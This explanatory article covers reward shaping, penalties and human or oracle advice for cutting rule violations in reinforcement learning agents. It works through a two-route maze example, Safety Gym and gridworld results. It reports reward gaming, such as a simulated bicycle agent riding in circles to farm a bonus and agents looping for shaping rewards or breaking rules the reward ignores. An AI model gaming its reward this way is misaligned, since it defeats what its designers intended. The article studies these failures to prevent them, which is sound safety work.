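# Reward shaping from annotated or oracle policies to reduce constraint violations in reinforcement learning agents

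## Background: rewards, policies and rule violations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, and after each action it receives a number, called the reward, that measures progress on its task. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. If a rule matters to the people who deploy the agent but does not affect the reward, training does not push the agent to follow it, and the agent will tend to break the rule wherever doing so is quicker.

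One family of remedies corrects the agent using outside information about how it should act. This information can come from people's labels of the agent's actions or from records of how humans behave in the same situation. A trusted policy or a benchmark's own answer key can replace both. The correction changes either the reward from which the agent learns or its choice of action.

### States, policies and action values

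The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state s (its position in a maze, say), takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the usual notation π(a|s) for the probability of taking action a in state s. The task reward is the number the environment gives for progress, before anyone adds a correction.

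The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to rewards further in the future. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

To act well the agent has to know what an action is worth in the long run. The action value, or Q-value, is its estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then continuing with its policy. Q-learning, one of the best-known algorithms, corrects the estimate after every step:

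Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward just received with the value of the best action a′ in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) uses SARSA, a variant that replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

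An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out that another action is better, so it has to explore. One common method is to take a random action with a small probability and the highest-valued action otherwise. Another is to convert the values into probabilities, so that higher-valued actions are chosen more often. With either method, the agent sometimes takes actions that it estimates to be worse, and some of those actions break rules.

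### A rule that the reward leaves out

In a small example maze, an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step. Two routes lead from the start to the goal. The shorter route takes 3 steps, one of which enters a forbidden cell, while the longer route takes 7 steps and avoids that cell. The example ignores discounting (γ = 1), so the return for each route is the sum of its rewards.

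| Route | Steps | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 1 |
| Clean | 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 |

Q-learning calculates these figures backwards from the goal. The last step of either route is worth 10 − 1 = 9, the step before it 9 − 1 = 8, and so on back to the start, where the short route is worth 7 and the clean one 3. Entering the forbidden cell doesn't affect these values, so the agent takes the short route, which is optimal under its reward. Any change to the reward must close this 4-point gap to make the agent take the clean route.

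The violations column comes from a cost function that the benchmark keeps separate from the reward. In the simplest case, this function returns 1 when the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robots that move among hazards and fragile objects, uses such on-off costs by default. Other benchmarks use a graded score. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), the agent moves over a grid of living cells, and the score is the distance between the green cells' final pattern and the pattern that would have formed if the grid had evolved naturally. A perfect score is 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4. The side effects need a separate score because the task reward in that experiment does not depend on the green cells.

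*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains this indifference in general terms, using the example of a robot that moves a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment places no value on the rest, so an agent can increase its reward by doing major damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. A designer who foresees the problem can penalise breaking the vase, but a room holds many other things the robot could break, and listing them all may not be feasible.

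Sometimes an agent breaks a rule by chance, even though the reward does not favour doing so. Wu and Lin built a room of 10 by 10 cells in which a robot must fetch milk while 16 babies lie on the floor. The robot earns 20 points for the milk and loses 1 for each step. There are 48,620 equally short routes, and those that cross a baby earn the same reward as those that go round. A small extra incentive to avoid the babies would therefore be enough. The two-route maze is harder because the route that follows the rule earns less task reward.

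*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned several such conflicts into tests. In one, which closely resembles the maze, the agent receives 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and a box blocks the direct path. The agent can push the box down, where it gets stuck, or take a longer path and push it sideways, where it can still be moved back. The visible reward has no term for the box's position. A second function, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The two learning algorithms in the study optimised the visible reward quite well but scored poorly on the hidden functions in the environments where these differed from the visible reward. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with a rule it could not observe.

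The same pattern appears in larger simulations. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated ball to reach a series of goals in an arena with 12 hazard zones. PPO, a widely used algorithm that ignored the hazards, earned a reward of 36.6 per episode at a cost of 100.4, against a limit of 25. A version with a penalty that adapts during training earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. The unconstrained agent therefore earned about 7% more reward by cutting through hazards. But on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, plain PPO ended within the limit even though it never took the cost into account. An agent is likely to break an omitted rule only if the task gives it a reason to do so or leads it to do so by accident.

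### Sources of correction and what they cost

The most direct source is a label on a single action. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes trainers giving these labels live, responding "right" or "wrong" as they watch the agent. This takes much less effort than demonstrating the task. Trainers make mistakes, so the Advise method of Griffith and colleagues (2013) assumes that a label is correct only with some probability C. In this line of work, "right" usually means that the action is the best one for the task, so in the maze a trainer thinking only of the goal could honestly call the forbidden step right. To reduce violations, the label has to indicate whether the action breaks the rule.

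The labels for that question can contain very little information. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the gridworlds from Leike and colleagues and tells the agent the layout and mechanics, but not what makes an action dangerous. In one gridworld, an item gives the agent 5 points and then randomises 90% of its later actions. One bit can signal danger, but not the reason for it, its degree or a better alternative. Someone also has to supply that bit repeatedly, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) notes that continual human feedback is in many cases expensive or impractical.

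An oracle avoids both the mistakes and the labour of annotation. It returns the benchmark's own labels, or the right action, whenever the training program queries it. This takes little extra work in a simulator, because the designers have already written the rule into the code, but oracles rarely exist outside simulators. Leike and colleagues point out that in real applications the performance function is only implicit in what the designer wants, and neither the designer nor the agent has access to it. Amodei and colleagues describe a middle case, where people could give the true answer but not often enough. A cleaning robot can ask the office staff whether a phone on the floor belongs to anyone, but it cannot ask about every object it picks up. Oracle results therefore show what perfect advice would achieve, and annotated text-adventure games allow a direct comparison with advice that is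 easier to obtain.

A less expensive option is a learned judge, a classifier that is trained on a limited set of labels and then uses some computation to answer each further query. It can judge situations that nobody labelled, but it will get some of them wrong. Amodei and colleagues list bad extrapolation from limited samples among their main causes of accidents. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei conjecture that a learned cost function should carry over between tasks better than a learned reward. For example, a prohibition on striking people applies whatever the robot is building. The conjecture is plausible, but it concerns the rule and does not make the classifier more accurate in unfamiliar surroundings.

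Recorded human behaviour shows how often people take a given action in a given state. Wu and Lin note that data from people pursuing the agent's own goal is costly and tends to come from few individuals, whereas data from people going about their business, such as walking through a shopping district, is much easier to gather. They argue that this second kind suffices, on the assumption that most human behaviour is ethical whatever its purpose. However, people may avoid an action because it is forbidden or only because it is inconvenient, and the records don't show which. Wu and Lin also did not use real records to test whether such data is cheap to collect. They simulated the "human" data with a random walk that followed ethical rules with 95% probability.

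An agent can query an expert policy in any state, before anything has gone wrong. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) emphasizes that advice arrives before the agent acts and can stop or redirect it, whereas feedback evaluates an action only after the agent has carried it out. In its experiments the adviser is a simple heuristic, available at every time step. In *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018) a human defines the advisory policy. The difficulty is obtaining such an adviser. If it could already do the whole task well, there would be little reason to train an agent, so in practice a useful adviser is one that can apply the rule but can't do the task, or one that does the task safely but slowly.

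### Two places to apply a correction

Reward shaping adds a term to the task reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s, a)

Designers first used reward shaping to speed up learning where rewards are rare, by giving the agent extra reward for intermediate progress. When the aim is to reduce violations, the added term h is typically a penalty, and the learning algorithm needs no modification. How h varies from state to state matters as much as its size, because one class of shaping terms does not change the optimal policies.

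Policy shaping leaves the reward alone and intervenes when the agent chooses. In the form that *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) takes from Griffith and colleagues, the agent multiplies two probabilities for each action and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) Pr_c(a) / Σ Pr_q(a′) Pr_c(a′)

Pr_q comes from the agent's Q-values, and Pr_c comes from a "critique policy" that summarises the feedback so far. Suppose an agent gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative 0.1, while the critique policy gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The products are 0.045 and 0.095, so after normalising, the chance of a violation falls from 90% to about 32%. If the agent had started at 0.98, the same critique would have reduced the chance only to about 72%. A soft critique has less effect as the agent's Q-values favour the forbidden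 action more strongly, and in the maze, training on the task reward has this result.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* lists value shaping, which alters the Q-values, as a separate category. When the agent uses the altered values only to pick its next action, value shaping changes the action probabilities, so it can also be called policy shaping.

### Three quantities to keep apart

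An agent that learns from penalties alone has to incur some before it can avoid them, so violations during and after training need separate counts. If the maze agent enters the forbidden cell in 300 of its first 1,000 episodes and never again, a count taken only after training would miss all 300 violations. For a simulated robot, only the count after training may matter, but both counts matter for a robot that trains among people.

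Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the final policy's return, its cost, and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. They concede that a run with violent swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can average out a bad beginning. Tomilin and colleagues instead measure training violations by the average excess over the permitted limit. Such a limit is part of the constrained Markov decision process, where the goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected violations stay under a set level. An agent that always stays just under its limit has an excess of zero but a cost rate well above zero.

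An agent's costs can be much higher during training than at the end. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained algorithms as they trained on a task where a simulated humanoid must walk forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four finished under the cost limit of 25, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O finished at 19.3, yet it exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 over the whole of training.

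Task reward is the third quantity, and the same experiment shows why it has to be considered alongside the other two. FOCOPS, the only algorithm that never exceeded the limit, had barely learned to walk. It finished with a reward of 228, while the penalty-adapting version of PPO reached 2,443 with a final cost of 12. Leike and colleagues address this with hidden performance functions that combine task performance and safety into one number, so an agent that does nothing can score below one that reaches the goal unsafely. This avoids rewarding idleness, but a better score may then reflect fewer violations, faster progress or both.

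## What a shaping reward can and cannot change

To stop a violation that the task reward favours, a shaping term has to change which policy is best. The best-known class of shaping terms cannot do this because it was designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Potentials, and why they cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. High numbers mark states that the designer thinks promising. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives the discounted change in potential on top of its task reward:

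F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. To prove it, add up the shaping terms that an agent collects on a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the next, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After n steps only two terms survive:

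γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these shrinks to nothing as n grows. If the episode ends, it vanishes provided that the final state has a potential of 0. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. The same holds from any later state, so every action value shifts by an amount that is equal for all actions in that state:

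Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shifting every action's value by the same amount cannot change which action is best. In lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that the identity holds for every policy, including bad ones. A policy that is 1 point worse than the best policy before shaping is therefore still 1 point worse afterwards.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added term that is not potential-based can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves. Such terms are therefore risky when the goal is only to speed up learning, but they are the only kind that can remove a violation that increases the original reward, because doing so requires changing the optimal policy.

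### The two routes again

In the maze, the short route earns 7 with one violation and the clean route earns 3 with none. Suppose that the second step of the short route enters the forbidden cell, and that a designer gives this cell a potential of −20 and every other cell 0. With γ = 1, the agent on the short route receives:

| Step | Task reward | Shaping term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the first cell | −1 | 0 | −1 |
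| Into the forbidden cell | −1 | −20 | −21 |
| Out of it, to the goal | 9 | +20 | 29 |
| Whole route | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The agent loses 20 points when it enters the forbidden cell and gains them back when it leaves. The clean route avoids the cell and still earns 3, so the difference between the routes stays 4. It would also stay 4 if the forbidden cell's potential were −1,000, or if the remaining cells had any other potentials. The loss and gain still cancel with discounting. At γ = 0.9, the agent loses 18 points on entry and gains 20 one step later, which are worth 18 after discounting.

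The cancellation fails if the final state has a nonzero potential and the routes end in different places. In a maze where the forbidden cell ended the episode, the agent would never receive the later reward that offsets the −20, so the −20 would work as an ordinary penalty. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) therefore recommends setting the potential of terminal states to zero. A designer who forgets this may reduce violations unintentionally, by an amount they didn't choose.

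Potential-based shaping does change what happens during learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such a term makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values include the potential. In the maze, the agent therefore starts with a Q-value of −20 for every action from the forbidden cell, which keeps it on the clean route until exploration corrects these values. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent needs at least 19 visits to the forbidden cell before its estimate for the short route exceeds 3, compared with 8 visits if it starts from zero. Random exploration produces these visits slowly, so a training run of fixed length may contain far fewer violations, but given enough time the agent returns to the short route.

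A potential can also make the agent learn to violate the constraint sooner. Ng and colleagues wanted to speed up learning, and the ideal potential for this is the optimal value of each state, because it reflects the long-run consequences of a move in the immediate reward. In one of their test grids, where each step has a reward of -1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, they approximated this value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. With the ideal potential for the maze, the agent would receive exactly 0 for every step on the short route and less than 0 for leaving it, which would lead it straight through the forbidden cell.

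Shaping with a potential also preserves ties between policies. In Wu and Lin's room of equally short routes, a potential shifts the return of every route by the same amount, so routes across the babies remain as good as routes round them. The initial bias may steer the agent towards a harmless route, which it may then have no reason to leave, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The same limits apply when designers build Φ from demonstrations or let it track progress through a temporal-logic rule, as long as the final state has a potential of 0 and F keeps its form.

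### The bicycle that rode in circles

The theorem was a response to bonuses that had produced unintended behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for driving towards the goal, without punishing it for driving away. By their own description, which Klassen quotes, the agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it collected the bonus for the half that led towards the goal and received no penalty for the other half. Later accounts, including Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, place the circles around the goal instead.

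Klassen reduces the problem to a line of positions with 100 points at the end. Each step carries a 1-point penalty, and each step in the right direction earns a 3-point bonus. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that moves back and forth forever earns more than one that finishes. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per position, the step back loses another 3 points. The two steps then lose 2 points in total, which is just their step penalties, so the agent has a reason to finish.

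In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the failure in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. They used a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom corner, and gave a bonus for every move right or down towards it. The agent that received the bonus directly got worse as training went on because it had found a loop that kept earning the bonus. The same kind of bonus did little harm on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, because that task requires the agent to go round in a loop for as long as possible. Whether an unpaired bonus does harm depends on the task, and the designer may not discover the harm until the agent has found the loop.

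A safety bonus can fail in the same way. If the maze agent receives 3 points for leaving the forbidden cell and no penalty for entering it, stepping in and out earns −1 − 1 + 3 = 1 point, and each repetition adds a violation. The agent then breaks the rule more often than it would with no correction.

Mirchandani and colleagues, who reward an agent for completing simple instructions on the way to a harder one, prevent such loops by giving the bonus for each simple instruction only once per episode. If the agent completes the whole task, the program subtracts all the bonuses from the final reward, scaled up to undo the discounting, so that a successful episode has the same return as it would without the bonuses. This subtraction serves the same purpose as the second term of a potential. It also means that the scheme, like a potential, does not help against a violation that lies on the best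 route.

### Fitting advice about actions into a potential

A potential over states cannot directly express "do not take this action here", which is the form that most annotations take. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action too. Their look-ahead advice uses the action that the agent will take next:

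F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Look-back advice compares the current state-action pair with the previous one, F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋₁, a₋₁)/γ, so the agent can compute it without knowing its next action. Wiewiora and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is for the look-ahead version.

The sum telescopes as before but leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its learned values before it chooses. Suppose an adviser gives the first step of the short route a potential of −5 and the first step of the clean route a potential of 0. The learned values converge to 7 + 5 = 12 for the short route and 3 for the clean one, so without the correction the agent would find the discouraged step even more attractive. With the correction, the values return to 7 and 3, again 4 apart. The advice works only at the start, when the learned values are all 0 and the agent compares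 −5 with 0.

Action potentials are also awkward to write down. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action in two neighbouring states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. When the agent moves from one state to the other, the difference in potential is 0, so the encouragement disappears. They wanted experts to be able to state the reward they had in mind for any action in any state and have the program convert it into a potential.

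Harutyunyan and colleagues' method trains a second set of action values, Φ, alongside the main one. Φ learns from the expert's reward with its sign reversed. At each step the agent receives the difference between successive estimates, γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a), as its shaping reward. Once Φ has converged, this difference equals the expert's reward on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ starts at 0, nothing needs to be added back to the Q-values, and an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value will follow an optimal policy for the original task.

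In the pole-balancing task, an agent given advice kept the pole up for an average of 9,982 of 10,000 steps in the last tenth of training, compared with 5,115 for an agent without advice. In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues then used the method to turn a policy learned on one task into advice for another.

A shaping reward that equals the expert's reward on average cannot also guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The agent is in effect learning from the task reward plus the advice, and the converse theorem allows that sum to have a different optimum. Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof by Harutyunyan and colleagues. The telescoping sum from step t onwards leaves −Φₜ(s, a), the current estimate, but the proof used the initial estimate Φ₀, which is correct only for the first state and action of the run. The remainder changes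 during training and differs between actions, so it favours some actions over others. A potential over states can change during training without this problem, because Φₜ(s) is the same for every action.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a 2-by-2 grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest path, even when they raised its initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.5. The original experiments had used only good advice, so they could not have revealed this. Adding back Φₜ restored the guarantee, but the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than an agent with no advice. Earlier shaping rewards were based on older values of Φ, and adding back the latest, more negative value discouraged the actions the expert had recommended.

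Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward untouched. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the reversed advice, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. Good advice sped up learning on both of the tasks from 2015, and on the small grid the agent recovered from bad advice. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the length of the decay with the quality of the advice in view: 5 episodes for the bad adviser on the small grid and 50 for the good one. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this fixed schedule as the weakness, since an agent may waste samples on bad advice or drop good advice too early.

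A more basic limitation is that the repair prevents constraint violations only while the advice has enough weight. Advice against the forbidden cell would keep the maze agent on the clean route while ξ is large. When ξ reaches 0, the agent chooses by Q alone, and Q is 4 points higher for the short route. To make the correction last, a designer has to stop the decay while the weighted advice is still worth more than 4 points, which gives up the invariance the method is meant to provide.

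*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists replay buffers and reward normalisation among the components of modern training programs under which an optimality guarantee must still hold. A replay buffer stores past experience for reuse, so if the potential has changed since the experience was stored, the stored shaping rewards may no longer cancel.

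### How large a penalty has to be

A plain penalty subtracts a fixed weight λ for each violation and never adds it back. The short route then earns 7 − λ and the clean route still earns 3, so the routes tie at λ = 4 and the agent prefers the clean route above that. A weight of 3.9 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, however long the agent trains, and weights of 5 and 50 both make the clean route optimal.

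In general, the weight has to exceed the task reward that the agent gives up for each violation it avoids. If the short route crossed two forbidden cells, a weight just above 2 would be enough. The threshold also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 5.39 and the clean one 0.10, and the penalty arrives on the second step, so λ has to exceed about 5.9. A designer can rarely calculate the threshold in advance, because it depends on the values of routes the agent has not yet learned. This is one reason to adjust the weight by trial during training.

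### What label errors do to the threshold

The calculation so far assumes that every violation incurs the penalty and nothing else does. Suppose instead that a judge flags a violating step with probability d and an innocent step with probability f, and that each flag costs λ. The short route has one violating and two innocent steps, and the clean route has seven innocent ones. Their expected returns are:

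Short: 7 − λ(d + 2f)

Clean: 3 − 7λf

If the judge catches half of all violations and flags one innocent step in ten, the expected number of flags is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 on the short route and 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 on the clean route. The expected penalty is 0.7λ on both, so the difference between their returns remains 4 for any weight λ, as it did with a potential.

The clean route wins only if λ(d − 5f) is greater than 4. The detection rate therefore has to be more than five times the false-alarm rate, and the weight has to exceed 4/(d − 5f):

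| Detection rate d | False-alarm rate f | Flags, short route | Flags, clean route | Weight must exceed | Clean route's return at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 10 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | no weight works | – |

If the judge misses violations but raises no false alarms, a larger penalty weight is an easy fix. Doubling the weight, for example, makes up for a judge that catches only half of the violations. False alarms are worse because a longer route has more steps that can be wrongly penalized. If the false-alarm rate f rose to 0.15 while the detection rate d stayed at 0.5, increasing the penalty would make the short route more attractive.

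The same reasoning covers any pair of routes. Let the rule-breaking route have v violating steps and m innocent ones, let the clean route have n innocent steps, and let G be the task reward lost by taking the clean route. A penalty works only if

λ [vd − (n − m)f] > G

so d/f must exceed (n − m)/v, the number of extra innocent steps for each violation avoided. The maze needs a ratio above 5. A detour that adds 100 innocent steps to avoid one violation needs a false-alarm rate below 1%, even from a judge that never misses. A classifier's accuracy on a test set therefore does not settle whether it is good enough to train an agent. The answer also depends on how long the permitted detours are.

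A penalty large enough to prevent the violation can also stop the agent from attempting the task. With d at 0.9 and f at 0.1, a weight above 10 makes the clean route better than the short one, but the clean route's expected return is then below −4, as the last column of the table shows. If the agent can end the episode at once for a return of 0, it will do that instead.

These formulas treat each error as an independent draw, which fits a tired human annotator better than a trained classifier. A classifier with fixed weights gives the same output every time it sees the same input. If it misses the forbidden cell once, it will miss it every time, and the agent will never receive a penalty there. If it catches the forbidden cell but also flags one harmless cell on the clean route, both routes incur λ on every trip and the gap between them is 4 again. In both cases the classifier's average error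 rate can still be very low, because the agent's route depends on the classifier's output in only a few cells.

### A penalty that needs no knowledge of the routes

With reliable labels, the remaining problem is to choose λ without knowing what each route is worth. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty from general properties of the environment. They consider tasks without discounting in which reaching an unsafe state ends the episode, and define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of such an ending as small as possible from every state. Their "Minmax penalty" is the reward that the agent should receive on entering an unsafe state:

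min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C }

R_MIN and R_MAX are the smallest and largest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the expected length of an episode from the worst starting state under the slowest policy that still finishes. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. It is 1 in a deterministic task and falls towards 0 as the outcome depends more on chance.

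Over a whole episode, a less safe policy can gain at most about (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D more task reward than a safe one. In the state where the two policies differ most, the less safe policy's probability of ending unsafely is higher by at least C. A penalty larger than the maximum gain divided by C therefore outweighs any task reward the agent could gain by taking the risk. If C is 0, the agent's actions don't affect its safety, so no penalty can help.

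In a small deterministic example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the goal is two steps away, the unsafe state is one step away, and each step costs 1. The formula gives a penalty of −2, which is exactly right because the agent loses 2 points on the way to the goal and will enter the unsafe state instead if the penalty is any less severe.

They also claim that any penalty smaller than the formula's leaves the optimal policy unsafe, but this does not hold in general. In a version of the maze where the forbidden cell ends the episode, entering it yields −2 in total and the clean route yields 3, so the agent avoids the cell without any penalty. Yet single-step rewards range from −1 to 9 and an episode can last at least 7 steps, so the formula requires a penalty of 70 or more. The bound is better read as sufficient but often much larger than necessary.

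D and C are hard to measure, so in practice the agent estimates the penalty as it learns. It tracks the lowest and highest values its value function has produced, and uses the lowest minus the highest as the reward for every unsafe state. If the worst reward it has seen is lower than that difference, it uses the worst reward instead. This estimate treats C as 1, but in a noisy environment accidental failures push the lowest value down, which compensates by making the penalty larger.

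Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested this on a grid with lava, where the agent gains 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 per step, and has a 25% chance of making a random move instead of the one it chose. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they made random moves more frequent, the learned penalty rose, but the failure rate also rose because the agent starts next to the lava and cannot always avoid slipping into it.

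The harder test was a Safety Gym task in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed it so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They added their penalty to TRPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, and compared it over 10 runs with plain TRPO and two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of 0. All three baselines achieved high returns but continued to collide often. The version with the learned penalty had far fewer failures and still completed the task, but its returns were lower. In a simpler arena with one large hazard, random disturbances to the robot's actions had little effect on its failure rate.

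The method gives every unsafe state the same maximal penalty, which makes the agent very cautious and treats breaking a vase as being as bad as hitting a baby. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty by severity as future work. They also assume that the program always recognises an unsafe state. If it makes mistakes, a large safety margin in the penalty can do harm. With a penalty of 70 in the maze, wrongly flagging 1% of safe steps would lower the clean route's average return by about 4.9 points, from 3 to −1.9. Estimating the penalty automatically could make this worse, because false alarms also lower the agent's value estimates, which in turn raises the penalty.

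## Reward terms computed from human or expert behaviour

A penalty works only if a program can recognise violations. The program could use records of human behaviour to do this, because people may consider an action wrong if they almost never take it. Wu and Lin used this idea to compute a reward term, which they call ethics shaping, from such records. The designer writes only the reward for the task.

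### From records to a reward term

Wu and Lin start with a list of state-action pairs recorded from people. They count each pair as a vote for that action in that state and convert the votes into a human policy, Pr_H(a|s), with a formula from Griffith and colleagues. The agent's policy, Pr_Q(a|s), gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's Q-value and a lower temperature T concentrates the probability on the action with the highest Q-value.

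The size of the added reward is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D = Σ Pr_Q(a|s) ln [ Pr_Q(a|s) / Pr_H(a|s) ]

The sum runs over every action available in the state. D is 0 when the two policies agree, and it grows when the agent favours actions that people almost never take. Two thresholds decide what the agent receives for taking action a:

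- a penalty of c_n D, if the agent is more likely than people to take a, and people take it with a probability below τ_n
- a bonus of c_p D, if the agent is less likely than people to take a, and people take it with a probability above τ_p
- nothing in all other cases

The designer chooses the weights c_n and c_p. Wu and Lin ask for a τ_n close to zero and a high τ_p, so that the term applies only to actions that people nearly always avoid or strongly prefer.

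Suppose that the milk-fetching robot stands to the left of a quiet baby, with τ_n at 0.05 and τ_p at 0.5:

| Move | Agent's probability | Human probability | Contribution to D | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across the baby | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.04 | −1.70 c_n |
| Down | 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.20 | +1.70 c_p |
| Up | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Left | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a D of 1.70. D depends on the state and not on the action, so the penalty for moving right and the bonus for moving down are the same size before weighting. With both weights at 1 and a 1-point penalty for every step, moving right across the baby gives a reward of -2.70, and moving down gives 0.70.

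### Three tasks with simulated people

Wu and Lin tested the term in three small simulations, using SARSA as the learning algorithm. In Grab a Milk, the 10-by-10 room described earlier, 5 of the 16 babies are crying. The agent comforts a crying baby by moving onto its cell but hurts a quiet baby by doing the same. In the two driving tasks, a car overtakes slower traffic and can steer left, steer right or go straight.

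| Task | Task reward | Rule that the reward omits | Effect on the rule | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | 20 for the milk, −1 for other steps | Avoid quiet babies, comfort crying ones | Fewer babies crossed, more comforted (1,000 runs) | Little change in convergence (150 runs) |
| Driving and Avoiding | −20 per collision, 0.5 for going straight | Do not run over injured cats | Far fewer cats hit (150 runs) | No significant change in reward or collisions |
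| Driving and Rescuing | As in Driving and Avoiding | Pick up confused elderly people by driving through their position | Many more people rescued (150 runs) | Slightly lower reward, similar collisions |

These results appear as learning curves with error bars rather than tables of counts, so the direction of each effect is clear but its exact size isn't. Wu and Lin conclude from the curves, which cover the training period, that the penalties reduce the total number of violations during learning.

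In Grab a Milk, the shaped agent comforted more babies than the simulated people did. The simulated people wander and react only to a baby in the next cell, whereas the agent's Q-values propagate the value of a bonus back along the route, so the agent can plan a path past several babies. An agent can therefore follow a rule more thoroughly than the people it learned from.

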